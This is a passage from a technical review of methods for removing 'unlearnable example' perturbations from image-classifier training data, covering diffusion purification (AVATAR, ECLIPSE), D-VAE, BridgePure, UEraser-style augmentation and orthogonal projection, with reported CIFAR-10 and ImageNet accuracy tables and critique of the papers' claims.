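*The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) turned this into a defence called AVATAR. The trainer adds noise to each poisoned image up to a chosen step $t^*$, then uses an existing diffusion model to run the backward steps from $t^*$ to zero. The noise masks much of the perturbation, and a diffusion model trained only on clean images is unlikely to restore it. The trainer purifies the dataset once and can then train any number of classifiers on it.

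In the main tests, $t^*$ was 100. On the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, $\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, so the photograph keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the scale from 0 to 255. This standard deviation is about five times the usual poisoning budget of 8.

Fine patterns should be easier to remove than coarse ones. The tinted 8 × 8 brown patch from the compression example has an extra 8 in every red value. Averaging over its 64 pixels reduces the noise from 41 to about 5, so the tint still shows in the average. The denoiser may well keep it, since a slightly redder brown is an ordinary colour for a photograph. A faint checkerboard also leaves a trace in the noisy image, but the denoiser will probably remove it with the noise because photographs rarely contain checkerboards.

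The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five runs. The last four columns differ in the images used to train the diffusion model. With clean training data and no defence, accuracy was 94.50%.

| Poison | No defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 with TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 15.75% | 89.43% | not tested | 84.85% | 61.70% |
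| NTGA | 11.49% | 87.95% | 86.41% | 83.07% | 75.62% |
| EM | 24.85% | 90.95% | 90.17% | 87.81% | 64.03% |
| TAP | 7.86% | 90.71% | 89.02% | 86.55% | 35.09% |
| REM | 20.50% | 88.49% | 88.26% | 85.84% | 60.16% |
| LSP | 10.82% | 85.69% | 82.97% | 79.52% | 74.96% |
| AR | 12.09% | 91.57% | 90.61% | 88.59% | 60.36% |

AVATAR did best on AR's fine noise and worst on LSP's coloured blocks. Like LSP's blocks, EM's noise is fairly smooth, but AVATAR removed it almost as well as AR's. A diffusion model trained on small ImageNet images worked nearly as well as one trained on CIFAR-10. Even a model trained on poisoned images helped, though least against TAP, the poison in its training data.

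On larger images, AVATAR's results varied more between poisoning methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where training on clean data gives 80.05% accuracy, AVATAR raised accuracy from 9.14% to 76.52% for TAP, but only from 13.28% to 39.79% for REM.

### How much noise?

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the content along with it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, prove one half of this. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of poisoned and clean images after noise up to time $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, changes at the rate

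$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=-\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2$$

where $g(t)$ is the strength of the noise. The right-hand side is never positive, so more noise can only bring poisoned and clean images closer together. But nothing in the argument is specific to poison. It also applies to photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, which is why the trainer has to stop.

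Dolatabadi and colleagues offer a theorem about where to stop. If the noise level satisfies

$$2\ln\frac{2\|\delta\|^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\ \le\ t^*\beta_{t^*}\ \le\ \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

then the average squared distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most $2(\mu+1)\Delta$. Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $d$ is the number of values in an image, $\Delta$ is the squared error that purification causes on a clean image, and $\mu$ is a positive constant. They conclude that larger perturbations require more noise, and that a poisoner therefore cannot have both strong protection and a good-looking image.

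The theorem is too loose to support that conclusion. A noise level can satisfy both inequalities only if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$, which makes the bound at least $5.6d$. Two images with values between −1 and 1 are at most $4d$ apart, so the theorem rules nothing out. The perturbation also hardly affects the condition. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, $2\|\delta\|^2$ is about 24, while $4d$ is 12,288.

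The experiments are better evidence. Dolatabadi and colleagues poisoned four CIFAR-10 classes with budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 and found that AVATAR did worse as the budget rose. They also tried $t^*$ values of 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400, and 100 worked consistently across four network designs.

The best noise level depends on the poison. In the tests in *ECLIPSE*, adding noise up to step 50 gave an accuracy of 88.27% on AR but only 55.07% on SEP. Continuing to step 150 removed more of SEP's perturbations and raised its accuracy to 83.99%. It lowered accuracy on AR to 84.37%, because AR's perturbations were already gone and the extra noise only damaged the photographs.

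A trainer with a different diffusion model can choose the noise level by purifying some clean images and measuring how much they change. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest accepting a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 decibels, which they got at step 100. At that ratio, purification typically changes each pixel value by about 19 out of 255, more than twice the poisoner's budget. It still helps, presumably because these changes don't follow a pattern that predicts the label.

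### Working with less clean data

AVATAR's main test used a CIFAR-10 model trained on all 50,000 clean training images, which someone training on poisoned data would not normally have. Two later methods use fewer clean images.

In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023) fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on clean images similar to the poisoned ones. They then add noise and denoise as AVATAR does, but guide the denoising to keep the output close to the poisoned image, both pixel by pixel and in overall appearance. This guidance is meant to prevent the model from producing a different plausible photograph. They call the results "learnable examples".

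In a later comparison by Wang, Lu and colleagues, whose own method appears below, Jiang's method used 10,000 clean images and reached between 90.39% and 92.07% on eight CIFAR-10 poisons, but only 58.60% on OPS. Staying close to the poisoned image may be a disadvantage on OPS, because the altered pixel is a large and conspicuous part of that image.

ECLIPSE starts without a pretrained model. The trainer needs 2,000 clean images, 4% of the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trains a diffusion model on them from scratch. After adding noise up to step 100 and denoising, the trainer converts each image to grayscale with a probability of 0.4 and adds a little Gaussian noise, which stays in the image. These last two operations are there because the small diffusion model leaves a good deal of poison behind:

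| Poison | Diffusion only | With grayscale | With final noise | All three | No diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 27.45% | 73.22% | 61.30% | 82.80% | 78.82% |
| REM | 35.74% | 67.48% | 77.33% | 82.72% | 75.51% |
| LSP | 39.93% | 81.58% | 68.70% | 84.58% | 80.08% |
| SEP | 44.97% | 41.30% | 84.07% | 82.85% | 14.66% |
| TAP | 86.63% | 86.31% | 86.94% | 86.13% | 83.32% |
| AR | 83.98% | 84.22% | 87.59% | 87.32% | 60.96% |

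The diffusion step works by itself against TAP and AR but fails on the smooth perturbations of EM, REM and LSP. Grayscale and noise without diffusion raise accuracy on those three to between 75% and 80%. The diffusion model is therefore mainly useful against SEP and AR.

ECLIPSE averaged 83.82% accuracy over eight poisons. JPEG at quality 10, which needs no clean data, averaged 79.48% in the same tests, though its average includes a ninth poison aimed at ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE also did less harm to clean data, leaving 90.43% accuracy compared with 85.23% for JPEG. The advantage nearly disappeared on ImageNet, where ResNet-18 averaged 62.1% with ECLIPSE and 61.9% with JPEG. The paper also reports that ECLIPSE beats AVATAR by more than 20 points, but the figures it lists for AVATAR are identical to those for ECLIPSE's own diffusion step trained on 2,000 images. They are therefore little evidence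 of how AVATAR performs with a good diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues add four extra copies of every clean image before training the diffusion model, and report gains of 4.5 points on EM and 4.9 on SEP. It's unclear why this would help, because their algorithm draws training images at random, and copying every image equally doesn't change the chance of drawing any given one. The gains may reflect variation between runs. Oddly, raising the share of clean images from 4% to 8% lowered accuracy on SEP from 82.85% to 65.51%. A better diffusion model might reproduce more of SEP's fine detail, but a single set of runs isn't enough to tell.

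### D-VAE: separating the perturbation from the image

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents D-VAE, a method that learns from the poisoned images and needs no clean ones.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a list of means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$. The decoder receives one random draw $z_j$ from each of these normal distributions and rebuilds the image from the draws. A penalty limits how much the draws can reveal about the image:

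$$\text{KLD}=\frac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The penalty, called the rate, is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, because the decoder then receives random numbers from the same distribution for every image. Recording anything about the image requires other values, which raise the penalty.

If the trainer sets a low limit on the rate, the VAE can't reproduce everything and leaves out much of the perturbation. It also leaves out part of the photograph. D-VAE therefore adds a second decoder that tries to predict what the first one missed, and minimises

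$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ \|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\big\|(x-\hat{x})-\hat{p}\big\|^2+\lambda\max(\text{KLD},\,k)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image, $\hat{p}$ is the second decoder's prediction of the missing part, and $k$ is the target rate. The factor $\lambda$ weights the penalty on the rate, which is zero while the rate stays below $k$.

The second decoder receives $z+u_y$, where $u_y$ is a list of numbers learned for the class $y$ and shared by all its images. This class-wise embedding separates the perturbation from the rest of the image. Most perturbations vary little within a class, so the embedding can encode the pattern they have in common. It can't encode details that differ from image to image, such as a particular cat's whiskers.

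The trainer applies the network in two stages:

1. With a low target rate ($k=1$ on CIFAR-10), train D-VAE on the poisoned images and subtract the predicted perturbation from each one.
2. With a higher rate ($k=3$), train a new D-VAE on these images and subtract its predictions too. Then pass the images through the network once more and keep the reconstructions $\hat{x}$.

The low rate in the first stage leaves most of the poison out of the reconstructions, and the second decoder can recover it from the missing part. These reconstructions are poor, but the trainer doesn't use them. The second stage keeps its reconstructions, so it needs a higher rate to preserve the photographs.

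### Why would a VAE drop the poison first?

Yu and colleagues derive an explanation from a model with two classes. Suppose a feature has mean $m_0$ in one class and $m_1$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both. Define

$$r=\frac{|m_0-m_1|}{2\sigma}$$

A poison works well when $r$ is large, because the classes are then far apart relative to the spread within each class. A classifier puts a large weight on a feature with large $r$, which shifts the learned boundary away from the correct one.

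The next step is to ask how hard the feature is to fit into a VAE, which favours draws that follow a standard normal distribution. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the feature is a mixture of two bell curves. Yu and colleagues prove that its divergence from a standard normal lies between

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

and increases with $r$. A weak feature with $r=0.1$ has a divergence of at most 0.005, so the VAE can keep it nearly unchanged. A strong shortcut with $r=10$ has a divergence of at least 1.6. A limit below that would force the VAE to bring the two curves closer together, which makes the feature less useful for predicting the class.

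The argument explains why a shortcut is hard to keep, but it would also apply to any natural feature that separates the classes very well. It also doesn't account for how visible a feature is, which probably matters. The loss measures squared error in pixel values, and a change of 8/255 adds very little to it. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces the loss more by recording the outline of the dog than by recording the perturbation.

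An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that both explanations are partly right. They compared their VAE with ordinary autoencoders, which limit information only by having narrow layers. At a similar reconstruction quality, the two removed EM about equally well, so limited capacity alone was enough for EM. The VAE did better on REM and LSP. It also gave higher accuracy than JPEG at the same reconstruction quality.

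### What D-VAE recovers

The predicted perturbations worked as poisons themselves. Yu and colleagues added them to clean CIFAR-10 images and trained networks on the result. Across the six poisons they tried, these networks had clean test accuracy between 9.6% and 28.6%, but they correctly classified between 91.3% and 100% of the original poisoned images, so the second decoder had evidently found the shortcut. It could also add the shortcut to new images. A D-VAE trained on 1% of the dataset, poisoned with EM, was used to alter the remaining clean images. Networks trained on those altered images had an accuracy of only 10.09%.

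The table shows the effect of each stage on eight poisons. In the third column, the trainer subtracts the first prediction but skips the second stage.

| Poison | No defence | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 11.10% | 12.78% | 78.62% | 89.21% |
| EM | 12.26% | 78.96% | 91.85% | 91.42% |
| TAP | 25.44% | 21.12% | 90.97% | 90.48% |
| REM | 22.43% | 25.44% | 82.06% | 86.38% |
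| SEP | 6.63% | 4.83% | 90.76% | 90.74% |
| LSP | 13.14% | 93.47% | 66.76% | 91.20% |
| AR | 12.50% | 11.49% | 91.39% | 91.77% |
| OPS | 22.03% | 41.57% | 51.71% | 88.95% |

Subtraction alone is nearly enough to defend against LSP, which makes sense because LSP's pattern is so regular within a class. It does nothing against TAP and SEP. Yu and colleagues attribute this to their adversarial perturbations, which vary more from image to image, so a class-wise embedding captures less of them. Reconstruction removes these perturbations. OPS needs both stages, since neither gets beyond 52% accuracy alone.

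Both stages together gave an average accuracy of 90.01% over the eight poisons, compared with 82.64% for JPEG in the same tests. On clean data, D-VAE lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 93.29%. When LSP was made stronger by raising its L2 norm to 4, accuracy was 86.43% with D-VAE and 41.41% with the best of grayscale, JPEG and bit-depth reduction.

The remaining loss of accuracy was larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with D-VAE averaged 66.20%, eleven points below training on clean data. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it averaged 75.00% over four poisons, compared with 80.52% for training on clean data.

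Purifying CIFAR-10 and training a classifier took 41 minutes on one graphics processor, while adversarial training took 229. However, the trainer has to choose the two target rates. Yu and colleagues chose them by assuming that the poison is nearly invisible, and used the same rates for every poison on a dataset. Four other pairs of rates lowered the average by less than a point.

### BridgePure: learning from leaked pairs

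A data owner may protect photographs with a public tool, such as Glaze, which artists use to alter their paintings. But anyone else can use the tool too. A trainer who finds a few unprotected pictures of the same kind, perhaps older posts or photographs somebody else took, can run them through the tool and compare the two versions of each. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this "protection leakage" in *BridgePure*.

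BridgePure uses the pairs to train a diffusion bridge. An ordinary diffusion model connects clean images with static, whereas a bridge connects each clean image $x$ with its protected version $x'$. In the default version, an image partway across is

$$x_u=(1-u)\,x+u\,x'+c\sqrt{u(1-u)}\,\epsilon$$

where $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and $c$ sets the amount of noise. The noise disappears at both ends. The network learns to travel from $u=1$ back to $u=0$, and it sees the protected image at every step. AVATAR has to hide the poison under heavy noise and then guess the detail it destroyed, but BridgePure can learn which changes to reverse and leave the rest of the image alone.

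The tests used 40,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Training on their clean originals gives 94.01%.

| Poison | No defence | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 13.52% | 93.86% | 92.48% | 93.56% |
| DC | 15.10% | 93.76% | 93.78% | 93.81% |
| EM | 23.79% | 93.64% | 93.73% | 93.87% |
| LSP | 13.85% | 93.76% | 93.84% | 93.93% |
| NTGA | 12.87% | 94.07% | 93.94% | 93.93% |
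| OPS | 13.67% | 93.31% | 93.49% | 93.50% |
| REM | 20.96% | 84.34% | 92.69% | 93.50% |
| TAP | 9.51% | 86.81% | 87.62% | 92.91% |

For most of these poisons, 500 pairs remove nearly all the damage. REM needs about 1,000 and TAP 4,000. For LSP, 100 pairs were enough to reach 93% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, 100 pairs restored accuracy on LSP to only 50%, and 200 pairs restored it to 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues tried four settings for each poison and reported the best result.

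BridgePure also worked on faces. With 500 pairs, accuracy on a set of 100 people rose from 1.72% to 87.80% for EM and from 3.24% to 82.48% for TAP, compared with 87.84% for clean data. In a test with paintings, five or ten pairs were enough to remove the visible traces of Glaze from the output of an image generator that imitated the artist.

BridgePure needs training pairs that suit the poison, and a bridge trained on one poison was of limited use against others. With pairs from CIFAR-100, it restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.43% on OPS and 90.26% on LSP, whose patterns are regular, but only to 30.22% on REM and 32.16% on AR. AVATAR, which relies on a model of what photographs look like rather than of what the poison does to them, reached 85.84% on REM and 88.59% on AR with a CIFAR-100 model.

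Some of the pairs were also more informative than those a public tool would supply. EM and REM compute all their perturbations together, and in the main tests the poisoner altered the leaked images and the protected ones in the same run. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment for three poisons, generating the pairs separately from the protected images. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy again exceeded 93%, but for EM they used only the class-wise version, which is easier to learn. It is unclear how well BridgePure would work against per-image EM or REM with separately generated pairs. A saboteur would not offer a public tool, so the trainer would have to find original copies of some poisoned images.

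### Why not train on the clean data instead?

The table below lists the requirements of the five methods and the lowest and highest accuracies reported for poisoned CIFAR-10. The accuracies come from different experiments with different sets of poisons, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What the trainer needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AVATAR | a diffusion model of similar clean images | 85.69–91.57% |
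| Jiang and colleagues | a diffusion model and 10,000 clean images | 58.60–92.07% |
| ECLIPSE | 2,000 clean images | 77.20–87.32% |
| D-VAE | only the poisoned images and their labels | 86.38–91.77% |
| BridgePure | 500 pairs | 84.34–94.07% |
| BridgePure | 4,000 pairs | 92.91–93.93% |

A trainer who has enough clean data to build a purifier might not need the poisoned data at all. This objection is hard to answer for AVATAR's main test, because the diffusion model had trained on clean copies of the images that the poisoner altered. Anyone who had those copies and their labels could train a classifier on them and get 94.50% accuracy. The ECLIPSE and D-VAE papers both call it impractical to assume that the trainer has such data.

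Dolatabadi and colleagues rightly reply that the clean data can come from somewhere else. When they trained the diffusion model and made the poisons on separate halves of the data, AVATAR worked just as well. The small-ImageNet model, which was available online, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most three points compared with a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers, it usually did slightly better than a model trained on the matching dataset.

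Diffusion models also learn without labels, and general pictures can't replace the specific ones a poisoner has altered. In face recognition, the clearest case, a company may have thousands of faces but no clean photograph of the person who protected their selfies. To simulate this, Dolatabadi and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people with a budget of 16/255 and purified them using a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits. Recognition of those people recovered for EM, TAP and REM, but not for LSP, whose coloured patches were clearly visible at that strength and survived the denoising.

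Wang, Lu and colleagues compared two ways a trainer could use a small amount of clean data of the right kind. They either added the clean images to the poisoned training set or used the same number to make pairs for BridgePure. The figures are averages over nine poisons.

| Dataset | Clean images | Added to the training set | Used for BridgePure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 49.3% | 91.9% |
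| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 80.3% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 49.6% | 73.4% |

Training a purifier on the clean images clearly works better than adding them to the training set, but that is a weak comparison, because a trainer who only adds them does nothing about the poison. JPEG compression, which needs no clean images, averaged about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson. ECLIPSE, which uses 2,000 clean images, therefore gains only a few points over JPEG. The images are still more useful in a purifier than alone, since a classifier trained on 2,500 clean images reached about 75% in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

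The objection doesn't apply to D-VAE, which averages 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any clean images. The other methods therefore have to beat that figure. On this dataset, using general clean photographs improves little on D-VAE, while using a few thousand pairs of clean and poisoned images made with the poisoner's own tool brings accuracy almost back to normal.

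## Can training be changed so that the network passes over the shortcut?

Purification is meant to remove each perturbation once, before training begins. A trainer can also alter the images differently on each pass through the data, so that the perturbation no longer predicts the label reliably. Ordinary augmentation helps little, because it changes the perturbation and the photograph in the same way.

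MixUp, which averages two images, is a clear example. With poisoned images $x_a+\delta_a$ and $x_b+\delta_b$ and a weight of $\lambda$, the result is

$$\lambda(x_a+\delta_a)+(1-\lambda)(x_b+\delta_b)=\big[\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b\big]+\big[\lambda\delta_a+(1-\lambda)\delta_b\big]$$

Mixup blends the perturbations in the same proportions as the labels, so a network can still work out the blended label from them. The same is true of CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another and weights the labels by area. CutOut usually blanks a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, which leaves three quarters of the perturbation. Cropping shifts the image by a few pixels, but autoregressive (AR) noise follows the same rule wherever it lies in the image.

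Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, tried CutOut, MixUp and CutMix on five poisons. Accuracy exceeded 40% only with MixUp on EM (58.51%) and on LSP (41.52%), and it never exceeded 12% on AR. Huang and colleagues had already presented resistance to augmentation as a strength of EM, and Zhu and colleagues call existing poisons highly insensitive to flips and crops. *ARMOR* (2025) concludes that augmentation makes existing poisons vulnerable, but its figures show only a partial recovery. A network trained with augmentation reached 50.80% accuracy on the poisoned classes when EM covered two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 26.19% when it covered five.

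### UEraser: training on the worst of several augmentations

Qin and colleagues, who also built the APBench benchmark, found that much stronger augmentation does work. Their method, UEraser, applies three operations to each image:

- PlasmaTransform changes brightness or contrast unevenly, following a random cloud-like fractal.
- ChannelShuffle puts the red, green and blue channels in a random order.
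- TrivialAugment applies an ordinary operation, such as a rotation or a shear, at a random strength.

The trainer draws $K$ random versions $T_1(x),\dots,T_K(x)$ of each image, measures the network's loss on each, and trains on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(T_k(x);\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Like adversarial training, this method trains on the version of each image with the highest loss, but it chooses from a few random augmentations instead of following a gradient. A network that has started to use the shortcut has a low loss wherever the shortcut is intact, so the augmentation has probably damaged the shortcut in the highest-loss version. The loss may also be high because the augmentation has damaged the photograph.

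By default, the trainer uses five draws per image for the first 50 passes through CIFAR-10. Accuracy on EM is around 80% by then, and one draw per image is enough for the other 150 passes. UEraser-Lite uses one draw throughout, so it never selects for high loss, while UEraser-Max uses five throughout.

A shorter workshop version of *Learning the Unlearnable* reports results for eight poisons, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

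| Poison | No defence | UEraser-Lite | UEraser | UEraser-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 21.24% | 90.78% | 93.38% | 95.24% |
| REM | 33.12% | 85.49% | 91.02% | 92.54% |
| HYPO | 72.12% | 85.67% | 87.59% | 88.67% |
| NTGA | 18.15% | 78.29% | 84.41% | 87.94% |
| TAP | 7.32% | 83.29% | 84.17% | 82.47% |
| LSP | 14.95% | 84.92% | 85.07% | 94.95% |
| AR | 12.04% | 87.12% | 88.64% | 89.82% |
| OPS | 15.20% | 68.50% | 73.22% | 81.84% |

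On clean data, UEraser lowered accuracy from 94.78% to 93.66%, a much smaller loss than with adversarial training or JPEG compression at quality 10.

Most of UEraser-Max's apparent advantage on EM in the table comes from longer training. Its 95.24% comes from 300 passes through the data, while the other two EM figures come from 200. With 300 passes, UEraser-Lite reached 94.19% and UEraser 94.83%. With 200, UEraser-Max reached only 92.12%. On LSP the advantage is real, since UEraser-Max reached 91.79% after 200 passes and UEraser 85.07%.

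Removing any one of UEraser-Lite's three operations lowered its accuracy against EM, from 90.78% to 69.24% without PlasmaTransform, 62.17% without TrivialAugment, and 48.05% without ChannelShuffle. ChannelShuffle probably matters most here because EM's noise depends on colour.

UEraser is slower than ordinary training. Qin and colleagues found that a network needs more than 150 passes through the training data to converge with UEraser-Lite, compared with about 60 normally. They estimate that selecting among $K$ draws takes about as much computation as adversarial training with $K$ steps. However, a trainer can evaluate the draws in parallel, while adversarial training must run its steps in sequence.

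### Why augmentation can reach what a small radius cannot

Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 can change each pixel value by at most eight steps. Augmentation can make larger changes and keep the subject recognisable, because distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. For example, swapping colour channels could turn a brown pixel of 120, 100, 80 into 80, 120, 100, which changes the values by 40, 20 and 20 steps, but a dog in the wrong colours is still recognisably a dog.

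The shortcut in the compression example was a patch tinted by adding 8 to red and subtracting 4 from green. Across the six possible channel orders, each channel gets +8 a third of the time, −4 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Every channel therefore gains about 1.3 on average, which is a slight brightening instead of a tint. A network could still learn to recognise all six versions, but that is harder than learning a fixed tint.

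The difference from adversarial training is clearest on OPS, where adversarial training reached 11.08% accuracy in the workshop tests and UEraser-Max reached 81.84%. Random rotations and shears move the altered pixel, and ChannelShuffle can turn a red pixel green or blue. ChannelShuffle can't change a black or white pixel, which may be partly why OPS was still the hardest poison for UEraser.

UEraser has no guarantee like the one for adversarial training, because the random versions it makes of a poisoned image almost never include the original. The evidence that it copes especially well with large perturbations is also weak. When Qin and colleagues raised EM's perturbation budget from 8/255 to 24/255, accuracy fell from 93.38% to 84.59% with UEraser and from 86.24% to 79.31% with adversarial training at a fixed radius, so UEraser's lead shrank slightly.

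Starting from a pretrained network can also help. Qin and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on EM's images. With no defence, it reached 66% accuracy, compared with 22% for a network trained from scratch. With UEraser, it reached about 95%. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* instead combines stronger augmentation with adversarial noise from simple networks.

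### Can a trainer learn which augmentations to use?

Qin and colleagues chose their three operations by hand. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets*, instead search for a good sequence drawn from five operations: thresholding, which sets every value above a cutoff to the maximum and every other value to zero; thresholding with those two outcomes reversed; changes to the colour channels; erosion, which spreads dark areas into light ones; and Gaussian blur. Thresholding and erosion are nonlinear. Much as bit-depth reduction does, thresholding removes a small change entirely unless it pushes a value across the cutoff.

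The search looks for the best sequence of three operations from a set of five, which gives $5^3=125$ candidates. With 18 operations there would be 5,832. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) presents a method called GAA, which uses gradients to learn the choice instead of trying every sequence.

The trainer first trains a surrogate network on the poisoned images until it fits them, which means that it has absorbed the shortcut. With this surrogate $f_w$ fixed, the trainer looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

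$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T_\pi(x)),y\big)-\lambda_1\big\|F(T_\pi(x))-F(x)\big\|_2^2-\lambda_2\big\|T_\pi(x)-x\big\|_2^2$$

where $T_\pi(x)$ is the augmented image and $F$ gives the features of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. An augmentation that breaks the shortcut should raise the surrogate's loss sharply. The two penalties keep the augmented image close to the original in content and in pixel values, since blanking the image would also raise the loss.

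Choosing one operation from a list is not differentiable, so during the search GAA applies every operation, takes a weighted average of the resulting images, and adjusts the weights. After the search, the trainer uses the weights as probabilities to draw one operation at a time, and follows UEraser's two-phase schedule.

Dang and colleagues compared GAA with random sampling from the same operations, and with UEraser. They fitted the policy to EM and then used it on other poisons as well. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

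| Poison | GAA, fitted to EM | Random sampling | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| SEP | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| AR | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| DC | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

The table leaves out TAP because the paper reports identical GAA and random-sampling figures for TAP and EM, which is probably a copying error.

GAA beat random sampling by 2.7 points on EM, the poison it was fitted to. That advantage is doubtful, because the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on the other two networks tested, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. On AR, NTGA and DC, the policy fitted to EM did 20 to 26 points worse than random sampling. The gradient search had concentrated on operations that break EM's pattern, so training lost the variety of operations that would have broken the other poisons' patterns.

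When Dang and colleagues fitted a new policy to NTGA, accuracy on NTGA rose from 54.95% to 85.88%. They also added grayscale to the available operations for this run. Grayscale alone undoes much of NTGA's effect, so some of the gain may come from it rather than from the fitting.

They suggest that a policy transfers well when the new poison is linearly separable in the way EM is. AR fits this explanation, but DC doesn't. They say they lack separability data for DC, but Yu and colleagues had found its perturbations perfectly separable. Even so, the fitted policy did 20 points worse than random sampling on DC.

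The failure to transfer matters less in practice because fitting the surrogate takes only the poisoned images and their labels, so a trainer can fit a fresh policy to each dataset. The larger problem for GAA is that UEraser, which uses three fixed operations and no search, did better on EM and NTGA even when GAA's policies were fitted to those poisons. A varied set of strong augmentations looks like a better choice against an unknown poison than a policy tuned to one pattern.

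### Orthogonal projection: removing what a linear classifier finds

If the shortcut is the easiest pattern in the data, a very simple classifier should learn it first. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) uses this to remove the shortcut. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the pixels of the poisoned images, removes from every image the directions the classifier uses, and then trains a network on what remains.

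Suppose each image has only two values. The first is the content, which has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. In clean images, the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, regardless of class. A classifier trained on clean data uses only the first value and has accuracy $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$.

The poisoner adds 1 to the second value in the first class and subtracts 1 in the other. The best linear classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives $w=(1,\,100)$. On clean images the second value is just noise, and accuracy falls to

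$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2\times1+100^2\times0.01}}\right)=\Phi(0.0995)=54.0\%$$

To remove the direction $w$, the trainer scales it to length 1, which gives $q\approx(0.01,\,1.00)$, and replaces each image $x$ with

$$x_r=x-(q\cdot x)\,q$$

Projection changes an image with values $(0.8,\,1.1)$ to about $(0.79,\,-0.01)$. This removes the shortcut and barely changes the content, so a classifier trained on the projected images gets back to 84.1% accuracy.

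Projection lowers accuracy if the shortcut doesn't dominate. If the second value also has a standard deviation of 1, the classifier weights both values equally, and removing $(1,1)$ leaves only their difference. The content and the shortcut cancel in that difference, so accuracy falls to 50%, from 76% with no defence.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the linear classifier has one list of weights for each of the ten classes. The trainer puts these lists in a matrix $W$, uses QR decomposition to find ten perpendicular directions $Q$ that span them, and multiplies each image by $I-QQ^{\top}$, which removes those directions. Before the final training run, the trainer only has to fit the linear classifier for 20 passes and project the images once.

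| Training data | No defence | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| LSP | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| OPS | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| EM, per class | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| EM, per image | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| REM | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
| TAP | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| AR | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |

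Projection works well against LSP and OPS because every image in a class carries nearly the same pattern. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues displayed the classifier's weights as pictures, they could see LSP's blocks and OPS's single pixel. OPS defeats adversarial training because its change is large, but a large change in a fixed place is the easiest kind for a linear classifier to learn.

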